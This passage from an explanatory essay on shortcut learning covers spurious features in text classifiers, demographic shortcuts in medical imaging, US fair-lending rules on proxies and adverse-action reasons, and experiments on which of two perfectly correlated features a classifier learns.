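Half the sentences with "wasn't" are positive, and so are half of those with "delicious". Every word passes Gardner and colleagues' check. But changing either "was" to "wasn't" or the adjective reverses the sentiment every time.

The first kind of correlation is usually more worrying. One can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "delicious" as an insult. Eisenstein argues more generally that the frequency of words and topics varies between settings, while the meanings of words are fairly stable.

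Neither approach explains why researchers object so much more to negation than to adjectives. In the toy grammar, "wasn't" and "delicious" both affect the sentiment, and either may correlate with it. A developer could balance the data so that one or the other stops predicting the label. Eisenstein writes that singling out negation requires a further reason, and he suggests a preference for features that are each directly relevant to only a few kinds of label. He also considers domain knowledge essential, such as knowing that the actors' names shouldn't change the verdict of a film review.

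### Irrelevant features and necessary ones

Joshi and colleagues supply some of that knowledge by asking how the correct label would respond to a change in the text. They use two quantities:

- The probability of necessity concerns examples that have the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

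The name "Spielberg" in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. A classifier that changes its answer when another director's name replaces "Spielberg" has made a mistake. The word "not" is often necessary, because a reader who ignores it in "The film is not good" will mistake a complaint for praise. But it is rarely sufficient, because a favourable review can contain it too, as in "I have not enjoyed a film this much in years".

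Word overlap is also necessary by this measure. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing one of the shared words with a random word, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", usually removes the implication. HANS shows that overlap is not sufficient.

Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can change the effect of almost anything in language. The definition can also be too lenient for very short texts. Suppose every review is "The film is good" or "The film is bad", with or without "not". Adding "not" to a positive review always makes it negative, so the word's probability of sufficiency is 1 and its spuriousness is 0. But a classifier that treats every "not" as negative will misread "The film is not bad". This error doesn't affect the spuriousness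 score, because the score depends only on what happens when "not" is added to positive reviews.

The distinction matters when developers try to correct a classifier. Joshi and colleagues compared word overlap with an irrelevant cue that they planted in MultiNLI by adding two exclamation marks, mostly to neutral pairs. Removing information about the exclamation marks from a network's internal representation barely changed accuracy, but removing information about overlap sharply reduced accuracy on high-overlap pairs without entailment, the group that such corrections are meant to help.

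Balancing the data also worked differently for negation words and word overlap. A network trained only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, did poorly on low-overlap pairs, even though overlap didn't predict the label in its training data. The low-overlap pairs required other knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. A developer therefore can't expect equal accuracy at every level of overlap, even from a classifier that has learned no false link between overlap and the label.

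### Rewriting a sentence without the cue

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for shortcuts in text:

1. The language model GPT-4o reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns, each with a line of code that checks for it.
2. The program keeps patterns that predict a label and do so again in a separate part of the data.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels each new version without being told the intended answer, and the program rejects the version if the two disagree.
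4. The researchers measure how far the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

They tested ten patterns from MultiNLI and confirmed that BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 percentage points on average. Reducing word overlap where it was high lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, depending on how they measured overlap. The pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label was "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The test did not confirm that either network relied on this pattern, but it used only 27 examples, so it might have missed a real effect.

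The instructions to GPT-4o define a spurious pattern as one that is "not logically necessary for the classification", and Ravuru and Srivastava describe negation as logically independent of the label. Joshi and colleagues call negation necessary. The two groups are considering different changes to a sentence. Deleting "not" from "The price will not rise" changes the meaning and may change the correct label, in which case a classifier should change its answer. Rewriting the sentence as "The price will stay the same or fall" removes the word but keeps the negation, so the answer should stay the same. The UNMASK test uses this second kind of change, so it measures reliance on the wording beyond what the meaning justifies.

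The test therefore assumes that each example has one correct label and that the rewrite preserves it. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted rewrites of inference pairs and found that 45 preserved the label. The other five were borderline, such as rewrites that changed "never" to "rarely". If one rewrite in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect classifier's average probability of contradiction would fall by up to 10 percentage points, which is more than the fall measured for negation. However, changed labels probably don't explain all the results, because for three patterns the same rewrites consistently affected BERT but not RoBERTa.

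Words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the labels of film reviews, but removing them while keeping the review's verdict changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. The test therefore found no reliance on these words. The rest of the review evidently contained enough evidence for the prediction, so the result does not mean that BERT ignores "terrible" or that it would be right to ignore it.

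### The wrong weight on the right word

Imagine one-sentence film reviews in these proportions, and two classifiers that handle "not" in different ways:

| Review | Share | Correct label | Classifier that ignores "not" | Classifier that always counts "not" against the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film is good | 45% | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| The film is bad | 35% | Negative | Negative | Negative |
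| The film is not good | 15% | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| The film is not bad | 5% | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The first classifier is right 80% of the time and the second 95%. No classifier that adds up a fixed number of points for each word can do better than 95% here, because "not" has to count against the film in one sentence and in its favour in another. To get every review right, a classifier has to let the effect of "not" depend on the adjective.

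"Not" also predicts a negative label in these reviews, since three quarters of the sentences that contain it are negative. It is spurious by Gardner and colleagues' condition, and so is "good". But hiding "not" from the second classifier would raise its error rate from 5% to 20%. The classifier should use the word, but it is wrong to give it the same weight in every sentence.

If the label is meant to record the reviewer's opinion of the film, "negative" is wrong for "The film is not bad", whatever rule the developer had in mind. How much the mistake matters depends on where people use the classifier, because its error rate equals the share of reviews that say "not bad".

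So naming the feature isn't always enough to identify a wrong reason. Given "The film is not good", the second classifier and a competent reader both answer "negative", and both would change their answer if "not" were missing. A critic who tested only that sentence would find that both rely on the same word in the same way. The difference appears only when they read "The film is not bad".

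## Race and sex in medical images and credit decisions

Critics object to errors that anyone can count, such as misreading "The film is not bad". They also object to features that make predictions more accurate when they consider relying on those features unjust or illegal. More than a quarter of the papers in Bell and Wang's survey cited this kind of harm. Race and sex are the usual examples, because they may predict an illness or an unpaid loan wherever people use the classifier.

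### Reading race from an image

Radiologists know of no obvious sign of a patient's race in an X-ray, but Gichoya and colleagues showed in *Reading Race* (2021) that neural networks can detect it. They trained standard networks on several kinds of medical image, labelled with the race that patients had reported. The networks predicted race with high accuracy, even on images from outside sources and on images that the researchers had cropped, corrupted or covered with noise. The researchers also ruled out some simple explanations, such as that the networks were recognising diseases more common in one group.

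Gichoya and colleagues stress that the ability to predict race is not itself the problem. Their worry is that a network could use race to misdiagnose every Black patient, and radiologists looking at the same images would have no way to notice. (Someone with the patients' records could notice, by comparing error rates between groups.)

As with the hospital cue, the fact that an image reveals a patient's race doesn't show that a diagnostic network relies on it.

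### Testing whether the attribute affects the diagnosis

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a way to find out. They mostly studied age, which is harder to judge than an irrelevant cue because the risk of many diseases really does rise with age. Their main example was effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from the NIH. The test has four steps:

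1. Train a network with shared internal layers and two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age.
2. Vary how the age output influences the shared layers during training. Some settings make the layers store more information about age, and others make them store less.
3. Freeze the shared layers and train a new output to predict age from them. The smaller its average error, the more the layers encode age.
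4. Measure how much the disease predictions differ by age, both in the share of ill patients the network catches and in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags.

The researchers trained five networks with each of 25 settings. If the networks that encode age more strongly also treat patients of different ages more unequally, the encoding is probably contributing to the inequality.

Guessing the average age for everyone gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. Ordinary effusion networks had an error of 11.9 years, so they encoded some information about age without being trained to.

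Brown and colleagues then dropped some training examples to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion. They also tested a network that diagnoses skin conditions, including acne. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks that encoded age more strongly were less fair.

| Training data | Average age of patients with the condition, compared with the others | Correlation between encoding and unfairness |
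|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years older | 0.22 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years older | 0.67 |
| Effusion, link removed | About the same | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years younger | 0.18 (not significant) |

The amount of information a network encodes was a poor guide to its fairness. Some networks trained on the strengthened data encoded age about as well as some trained on the balanced data, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Yet performance differed by about 47% per decade of age for those trained on the strengthened data and by 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data.

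The acne network was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the correlation for acne is close to the one for the original effusion data, even though only one of the two meets the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test may have missed a small effect.

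For race, the researchers used another public collection of X-rays and a network that detects an enlarged heart. The correlation was 0.47, so encoding race did appear to make the network less fair to Black or White patients. Some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary one and just as accurate. With the strengthened age data, by contrast, weakening the encoding of age roughly halved the unfairness but slightly lowered accuracy.

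*ShortKit-ML*, a 2026 set of tools for finding shortcuts in medical image networks, reviews studies in which sensitive attributes could often be recovered from a network's internal representation. According to *ShortKit-ML*, some traces of these attributes may remain even after developers try to remove them.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at another

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether a network corrected for demographic shortcuts stays fair in new settings. They studied radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, using data that included six collections of chest X-rays from around the world. They found that networks use demographic shortcuts, and that correcting these can close the gaps between groups on data like the training data. But the networks that were fairest on such data were often not the fairest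 in new settings. Networks that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer there.

A classifier's fairness, like its accuracy, depends on where it is used, so a correction that works at one hospital can fail at another. Suppose one hospital examines most of its older patients with an old scanner that lowers a network's scores by 10 points. Adding 10 points to older patients' scores makes the error rates for older and younger patients equal. At a hospital that examines everyone with the same scanner, the extra 10 points would create a gap between the two groups.

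### Risk factor or forbidden proxy

Doctors accept some uses of the same attributes. Brown and colleagues note that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so a network that ignored sex or skin tone might do worse. They also warn that relying on these attributes can increase errors for unusual patients, such as men with breast cancer.

A fairness measure can't by itself separate an acceptable use from an unacceptable one. Imagine a disease that affects 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones. A scan shows a strong sign, a weak sign or none:

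| | Strong sign | Weak sign | No sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Patients without it | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Doctors want to refer anyone whose probability of disease is at least 30%. By Bayes' rule, a weak sign means a probability of 33% for an older patient but 10% for a younger one. A strong sign is enough for referral at either age. A classifier that uses age therefore refers older patients with either sign, and younger patients only with a strong one. It catches 90% of the older patients who are ill and 60% of the younger ones, and it wrongly flags 20% of healthy older patients and 5% of healthy younger ones. These differences make it unfair by the measure Brown and colleagues used.

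If there are equal numbers of older and younger patients, a classifier that ignores age would refer only patients with a strong sign. It catches 60% of the ill and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy at every age, so it is perfectly fair by the same measure. But among 1,000 older patients, it misses 60 more cases while making 120 fewer unnecessary referrals. Younger patients gain nothing, because their referrals don't change.

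The difference between a risk factor and a forbidden proxy depends partly on facts. The older patients in the example really do have the disease more often. If doctors had merely tested them more often, the records could contain the same 20% and 5%, and a classifier that used age would repeat the doctors' habits. As in the asthma case, it may be impossible to tell from the records alone which is true.

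The rest is a judgment about how much accuracy justifies how much inequality. Brown and colleagues define shortcut learning as an effect of the attribute that harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what counts as considerable. Two hospitals could accept the figures in the example and still disagree about whether 60 more cases are worth 120 needless referrals. For race, Brown and colleagues make the judgment in advance. They treat race as a social construct similar to a spurious correlation, so they do not look for a legitimate medical effect to weigh against the unfairness.

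### A written list of forbidden reasons

US credit law avoids some of this uncertainty by listing the reasons that lenders may not use. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to ban discrimination by sex or marital status, and extended it in 1976. It now covers:

- race, colour, religion, national origin, sex and marital status
- age, if the applicant is old enough to sign a contract
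- income from public assistance
- the applicant's past use, in good faith, of rights under consumer credit law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. The current version, from the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect in July 2026.

Under these rules, a statistically sound credit scoring system may use age as a variable, as long as it doesn't count an elderly applicant's age against them. It may not use any other item on the list. The CFPB also treats a lender as scoring age if it uses separate scoring systems for different age bands and one of the narrower bands includes the elderly. The lender must then make sure that this doesn't put the elderly at a disadvantage as a class.

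The list settles cases that accuracy can't. If men and women with the same income and debts repaid their loans at different rates at every bank in the country, sex would be a useful and stable predictor. A lender that used it in its scoring system would still break the rule, even with good intentions. A doctor who used sex to estimate the risk of breast cancer would be using the same attribute in the same statistical way, and the difference is that Congress has banned it in lending.

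### Features that stand in for a listed one

Removing a variable from a scoring system doesn't remove the information it carries. Imagine two groups of applicants of equal size in a city with two areas:

| | Live in the north | Live in the south | Fail to repay, in either area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| Group 2 | 20% | 80% | 10% |

A lender that doesn't record the groups will find that 6% of northern borrowers and 9% of southern ones fail to repay. Area predicts repayment only because it predicts the group. Within each group, northern and southern borrowers have the same risk. The lender therefore treats a southern member of group 1 as having a 9% risk, although that person's risk is 5%.

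Other features, such as how much an applicant already owes, predict repayment within each group and may also differ between groups. Many real features probably do both. A researcher with records of each applicant's group can measure how much of a feature's predictive value comes from standing in for the group.

Until July 2026, Regulation B included an "effects test" that applied to the use of such features. A practice that looked neutral could be illegal if it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend it to. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it served a legitimate business need that less unequal means couldn't reasonably meet as well.

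The CFPB has now removed that test. Under the current rule, a neutral feature is illegal only if it is a proxy for a protected characteristic and somebody designed or applied it to help or harm people because of that characteristic. Suppose two lenders use models that score the area where applicants live. One chose the feature because it tracks race, and the other because a program found that it predicts repayment. Only the first lender breaks the rule, even if their data, models and decisions are identical.

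Here the designer's intention does determine the verdict, because regulators made intention part of the standard. Contrary to the relativity argument, the lender doesn't decide which reasons are acceptable. Whether a lender had the relevant intention is a question of fact, even if it is hard to prove.

The change also shows that legal and moral standards can differ. The area had the same effect on applicants before and after the rule changed. If someone thought it was an unjust reason to refuse a loan, the CFPB's new regulation gives them no grounds to change their mind.

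The dispute over the change is mainly about how to read the 1974 Act. The CFPB argues that the Act, unlike the housing and employment laws, contains no wording about the effects of a practice, and that an effects test pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also argue that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replies that lenders who use neutral features as a pretext will still be liable, and that the wording of the Act outweighs the report.

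The courts have not yet decided. According to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May 2026 but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and both sides will file arguments until January 2027. In October, Rouzer (2026) announced a second lawsuit on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule was still in force in November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Lenders can still face claims based on effects under other laws, including the Fair Housing Act.

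Regulators can disagree about whether a feature is a proxy. In 2023, the CFPB and the Department of Justice warned lenders that relying too broadly on immigration status might amount to discrimination by national origin. They added that how long an applicant has had a Social Security number could be a proxy for immigration status. Mondaq's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance On Immigrant Fair Lending* reports that the agencies withdrew the warning in January 2026. The CFPB objected that Regulation B explicitly allows lenders to consider immigration status, and that knowing how long an applicant has had the number helps lenders comply with rules against money laundering. Both points about the number may be true, since a feature can be a proxy for one purpose and useful evidence for another.

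### Telling applicants the reasons

Lenders must also explain their refusals. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must include the main ones, and saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

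The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must be factors the system actually scored. A lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to credit. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against them. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

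The lender may choose how to identify the principal reasons. The commentary describes two methods, which compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for either those who only just passed or all applicants. In this invented example, an applicant needs 60 points and has 45:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 34 |
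| Length of employment | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 45 | 61 | 73 |

Compared with those who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on length of employment, by 8 points. Compared with all applicants, the applicant falls furthest behind on income, by 14 points. A lender that gives only one reason for the refusal could accurately name either. The choice would matter less if the lender listed all three factors.

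Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such statements depend on assumptions that people easily overlook. They compare principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which tell applicants what change would have led to a different decision, such as earning $5,000 more. They identify four assumptions behind the belief that these explanations are useful:

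- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job raises their income but resets their length of employment, so they may be refused again.
- The data provide a common scale for different features. One lender's data may equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income, and another's with $10,000, so the two may give different explanations.
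- The features matter only for this decision. Someone may need to change jobs for the health insurance, whatever that does to their credit.
- The model is stable, gives a simple yes or no, and responds to each feature in one direction. A model might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job over those who have stayed longer. An applicant told only "length of employment" wouldn't know whether theirs was too short or too long.

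These objections are mainly about how useful the explanations are, and a reason can be accurate without being useful. But Barocas and colleagues also argue that the law doesn't define a principal reason precisely, and that this gives lenders considerable power. A lender chooses which features to disclose, and may do so in its own interest. A counterfactual explanation that picks out the easiest feature to change could hide that a decision depended largely on race. Principal reasons are better suited to exposing this, because they are meant to show what counted against the applicant, including things the applicant can't change.

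They can do so only if race is one of the factors the system scores. In the city with two areas, a lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that the principal reason was where they live. The applicant couldn't tell from the notice that the area predicts repayment only as a proxy for group membership. Someone would have to compare many borrowers' records, and know which group each borrower belonged to, to discover that.

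## Text classifiers trained on two perfectly matched features

In the city with two areas, a researcher could show that area predicted repayment only as a proxy for group, because both groups had members in both areas. If all of group 1 lived in the north and all of group 2 in the south, the researcher could not compare people from the same group who lived in different areas. Training data in which two features always occur together are therefore a hard test for the idea that a reason can be wrong regardless of what anyone wants, because each feature predicts the label perfectly and neither looks worse than the other.

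In 2026, researchers using an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built hundreds of datasets of this kind to see which feature a text classifier would use.

### Spanish code and English prose

In their main example, one class consisted of computer code in Spanish and the other of English prose. The researchers trained a language model to answer "X" for the code and "Y" for the prose, without telling it what the letters stood for. They then tested it on the two missing combinations:

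| Passage | In the training data | Answer when sorting by language | Answer when sorting by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | Yes, labelled X | X | X |
| English prose | Yes, labelled Y | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | No | X | Y |
| English code | No | Y | X |

The model followed the language. It grouped Spanish prose with Spanish code, and English code with English prose.

A developer who wanted to detect code would call this a failure. But a developer who wanted to detect Spanish, and whose Spanish examples happened to come from programmers, could have used the same passages and labels and would be satisfied. The relativity argument is strongest here because the letters mean nothing apart from the examples, so "X" is neither right nor wrong for Spanish prose until somebody decides what X stands for. By contrast, a classifier that labels a bee "hummingbird" is wrong by the ordinary meaning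 of the word.

Earlier proposals for finding bad cues in the data don't help here. Invariant risk minimization rejects features whose relationship to the label changes between batches, but both features match the label in every passage, however the passages are divided. Counting words would flag Spanish words and programming keywords alike. Under the definition that compares training with deployment, a feature is spurious only if, in training, it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides. Language adds nothing to knowing whether a passage is code, so it is not spurious by that definition, even for a classifier that uses only language.

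### A ranking that predicts the winner

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, including medical topics, formal style, lying, capital letters and a planted nonsense word. For 663 of the 666 possible pairs, they could write passages with all four combinations of the two features being present or absent. They trained classifiers on each of these 663 pairs in both directions, for example on Spanish code against English prose and on English code against Spanish prose, which gave 1,326 contests.

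Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked that each passage had the intended features.

The researchers trained classifiers based on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, in two main ways. They fine-tuned some, adjusting the model's weights until it gave the expected letter. For others, they left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on its activations, which are the numbers the model computes while reading a passage.

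They scored each contest in log-odds, which are 0 when a classifier finds both answers equally likely and grow as it becomes more confident in one of them. Suppose a classifier favours the answer that fits the language by 6 on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code. The average, 5, is the margin by which language beats code. The researchers then looked for one number per feature, its strength, such that

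margin of A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

They chose the strengths that best fitted all the margins at once, much as chess ratings summarise many games. If language has a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the formula gives the margin of 5. If formal style has a strength of 1, code should beat it by 2 and language should beat it by 7.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the missing result. They predicted the correct winner for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first also beat the third 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Differences in passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, so length doesn't explain the ranking.

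The strongest features included the language of a passage and "leetspeak", spelling that replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice, flattery and references to being an AI were among the weakest.

A short calculation suggests why probes behave so regularly. Treat a passage's average activations as a point in space. Suppose Spanish moves the point by an arrow u from a central position and English by −u, while code moves it by v and prose by −v. Spanish code is then at u + v and English prose at −u − v. A simple probe measures how far a passage lies along the direction from one class to the other, which is u + v. Spanish prose is at u − v, so its score is

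(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|²

If u has length 3 and v has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5, and the probe puts Spanish prose in the same class as Spanish code. If the lengths were swapped, the probe would classify the text by whether it is code instead of by its language. The probe therefore uses whichever feature moves the activations further. In the experiments, the size of this movement predicted a feature's strength well for probes but much less well for fine-tuning.

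### Why a strong feature isn't a right one

The ranking of features by strength depends on how the developer trains the classifier. Across the 37 features, the rankings from probes and from fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order. Two developers with the same passages could therefore get classifiers that use different features because one trained a probe and the other fine-tuned the model. This is a reason not to treat the stronger feature as the natural reading of the examples and a weaker one as something the developer has to request.

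The way the features are paired can also affect which one a model uses. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones sorted by mood, but when the confident passages were sad and the hesitant ones happy, it sorted by confidence. If whichever feature a model picks were automatically the right one, the right feature would have changed with the pairing, even though neither developer had said anything about mood or confidence.

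The rankings are more stable between models than between training methods. Probe rankings from four other language models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ranking, while fine-tuning rankings had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92. This makes the ranking useful for predicting what a classifier will do, but it is a fact about language models and training methods, just as a person's tendency to notice colour before shape is a fact about human vision. We can't learn what X means from either fact.

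The researchers designed the experiments and wrote the report, but the automated system carried out most of the work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. They worry most about the generated passages, because they checked only some of them. Fine-tuning was also erratic when two features were about equally strong. In about 40% of those runs, the model gave the same letter for nearly every passage and so used neither feature.

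### Definitions that need no designer

The experiments leave open whether some other property of the data or the network could mark a feature as wrong. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. One possible criterion based on this distinction is that a network errs when it prefers a more available feature to a more predictive one.

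Hermann and colleagues tested networks on artificial data in which each example contains two hidden numbers. The sign of each number points to one of two labels, and the researchers control how often it is correct. They make one number more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. They then define

shortcut bias = the network's reliance on the shortcut − the best possible classifier's reliance on it

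The test for reliance uses 900 combinations of the two numbers and checks which number's sign the answers follow more closely. The best classifier is the baseline because some reliance on the easier feature may be justified.

When both features were correct 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one that was more available. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Linear networks showed little of this bias, but adding a single nonlinear layer produced it, and deeper networks were more biased. For pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, an image classifier also relied more on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive.

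A network with this bias makes more errors than necessary on the kind of data it was trained on. Anyone can establish this without asking which feature the designer wanted. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the measurement of availability to realistic datasets by calculating how quickly a network would learn each feature.

Most critics have a different fault in mind, however. The definition identifies features that a network uses too much given its training data, whereas the complaint about colour in the coloured digits experiment was that it would fail on other data. Colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, so a network that relied on colour was making good use of its training data. By this definition, the mistake would have been to rely on shape because it was easier to extract.

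Whether the definition applies to two equally predictive features depends on whether they make the same errors. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature varies partly independently of the other, so a classifier can use one to correct the other. If each feature is right 90% of the time and the two are related as they are in these experiments, the best combination is right about 92% of the time. A network that uses only the easier feature is about 2 percentage points less accurate, and this counts as a bias under the measure.

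When all the Spanish texts are code and all the English texts are prose, a classifier can score perfectly on the training distribution by sorting by language, sorting by code, or requiring both. No single best classifier exists whose reliance could serve as the baseline, so the bias has no definite value. Hermann and colleagues' model excludes this case by letting each feature vary partly independently of the other.

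*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* offers a definition that does apply to such features, provided that one considers passages outside the training data. A feature is core if two inputs share its value exactly when they share the correct label. To decide whether language is a shortcut relative to code, one compares two kinds of pairs:

- pairs that differ in language but not in code, such as Spanish code and English code
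- pairs that differ in code but not in language, such as Spanish code and Spanish prose

For each kind, one takes the share of pairs to which the network gives matching labels and subtracts the share whose correct labels match. Language is a shortcut if its score is lower than the score for code. These are the scores for a network that sorts entirely by language:

| Correct meaning of X | Score for language | Score for code | Result |
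|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | Language is a shortcut |
| Spanish | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Neither feature is a shortcut |

Shortcut bias is half the difference between the scores, so it is 1, the maximum, in the top row and 0 in the bottom row. The network gives the same answers in both rows. Only the correct labels for Spanish prose and English code have changed, and the training data contain neither. The definition starts from a function that gives the correct label for every possible input, so it gives an exact result once those labels are specified, but someone still has to specify them.

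The definition of a shortcut is also very broad. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* proves that if a task has a core feature and a network gets some but not all answers right, some feature counts as a shortcut. In a two-class task, any property with two values can be a feature, so the network's own answers would often qualify. A network that made a few random errors would then have a shortcut, even though no critic could name a cue it was following.

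The same work finds that training settings affect which feature a network relies on. On coloured digits, networks learned colour quickly and shape later. They relied less on colour when each training step used fewer examples, although this setting doesn't define what the label means.

### Telling a classifier which feature to use

If the data don't identify the intended feature, a developer has to identify it another way. For pictures, Ross and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person could mark the regions that should not affect the answer. Training then penalises the network for errors and for sensitivity to small changes in those regions. A developer could use such marks to stop a horse classifier from relying on the source tag in the corner. Marks are harder to use on Spanish code, where a single word can show both that the text is in Spanish and that it contains code.

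A person can instead mark features inside a model. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes a probe trained to predict people's professions from biographies in which gender matched profession perfectly. On biographies in which the two were unrelated, the probe was 63% accurate, compared with 93% for one trained on such biographies from the start. With a method called SHIFT, people examine the internal features that influence a classifier and remove those they consider irrelevant. After this and some further training, the biased probe also reached 93%. People had to decide to remove gender instead of profession, because the training data gave no reason to choose one over the other.

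Instructions are a more flexible way to specify a feature. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train language models to follow requests to focus on one feature or ignore another. The expected answer depends on the request. In one collection of film reviews, the name "Spielberg" often appears in positive reviews. For a review that calls a Spielberg film dull, the expected answers would be:

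| Instruction | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| None | Negative |
| Focus on the sentiment | Negative |
| Ignore the director's name | Negative |
| Focus on the director's name | Positive |

The review and the model stay the same, but the name is the wrong reason under the first three instructions and the right one under the last. Lamb and colleagues report that their method steers models, including with features that did not appear in the training instructions. To apply it, they first have to decide which feature is core and which answer each cue suggests. In their controlled experiments, they also make each cue unrelated to the correct label, so the model sees many examples in which the cue suggests the wrong answer.

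*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that combine text, pictures and sound. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds several sets of small adjustments, each assigned to a kind of evidence such as meaning, visual appearance or background. A separate component uses the instruction to give each set a weight between 0 and 1. A request to classify a film by its plot and ignore its poster should raise the weight for meaning and lower the weight for appearance.

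During training, Chung and colleagues sometimes replace the correct label with one that the cue suggests, but they always test against the original labels. Their instructions are therefore meant to change the evidence the model uses but not the task. Under Lamb and colleagues' scheme, an instruction to focus on a cue also changes the correct answer. A developer who tells a classifier to "use the poster" may mean either "judge the genre from the poster" or "tell me which genre the poster suggests", and a model can satisfy one request while failing the other.

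The Redwood researchers tried naming the intended feature in the prompt. This moved fine-tuned classifiers towards the named feature in the large majority of cases. It usually helped when the classifier would otherwise have favoured the other feature, although some of the strongest features did slightly worse when named. It hardly affected probes, even though the instruction came before the passage and could have changed how the model processed it. The instruction evidently changed the model's answer without much changing the activations that the probe used. A developer who writes a clear specification may therefore still get a classifier that doesn't follow it.

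Extra examples can also supply the specification. The researchers added one of the missing combinations to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature. In the main example, this could mean adding Spanish prose labelled "Y". That rules out sorting by language, but two simple rules still fit:

- answer X for any code
- answer X only for code in Spanish

The rules give different answers for English code, the one combination still missing. Across the 663 pairs, the added examples gave the intended result on the missing combination 69% of the time. They tended to fail when the unwanted feature was much stronger, and the failures mostly involved behaviours such as lying. Adding examples of both combinations missing from the original data would determine the answer for all four, but somebody has to decide how to label those examples.

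### Two digits and a swapped reading

A developer can sometimes write down the intended concepts and still end up with a model that hasn't learned them. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network turns an input into named concepts, and a fixed logical rule computes the answer from them. Suppose the network reads two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, and the rule is XOR, which gives 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The training data contain the pictures and the final answers, but no labels for the individual digits.

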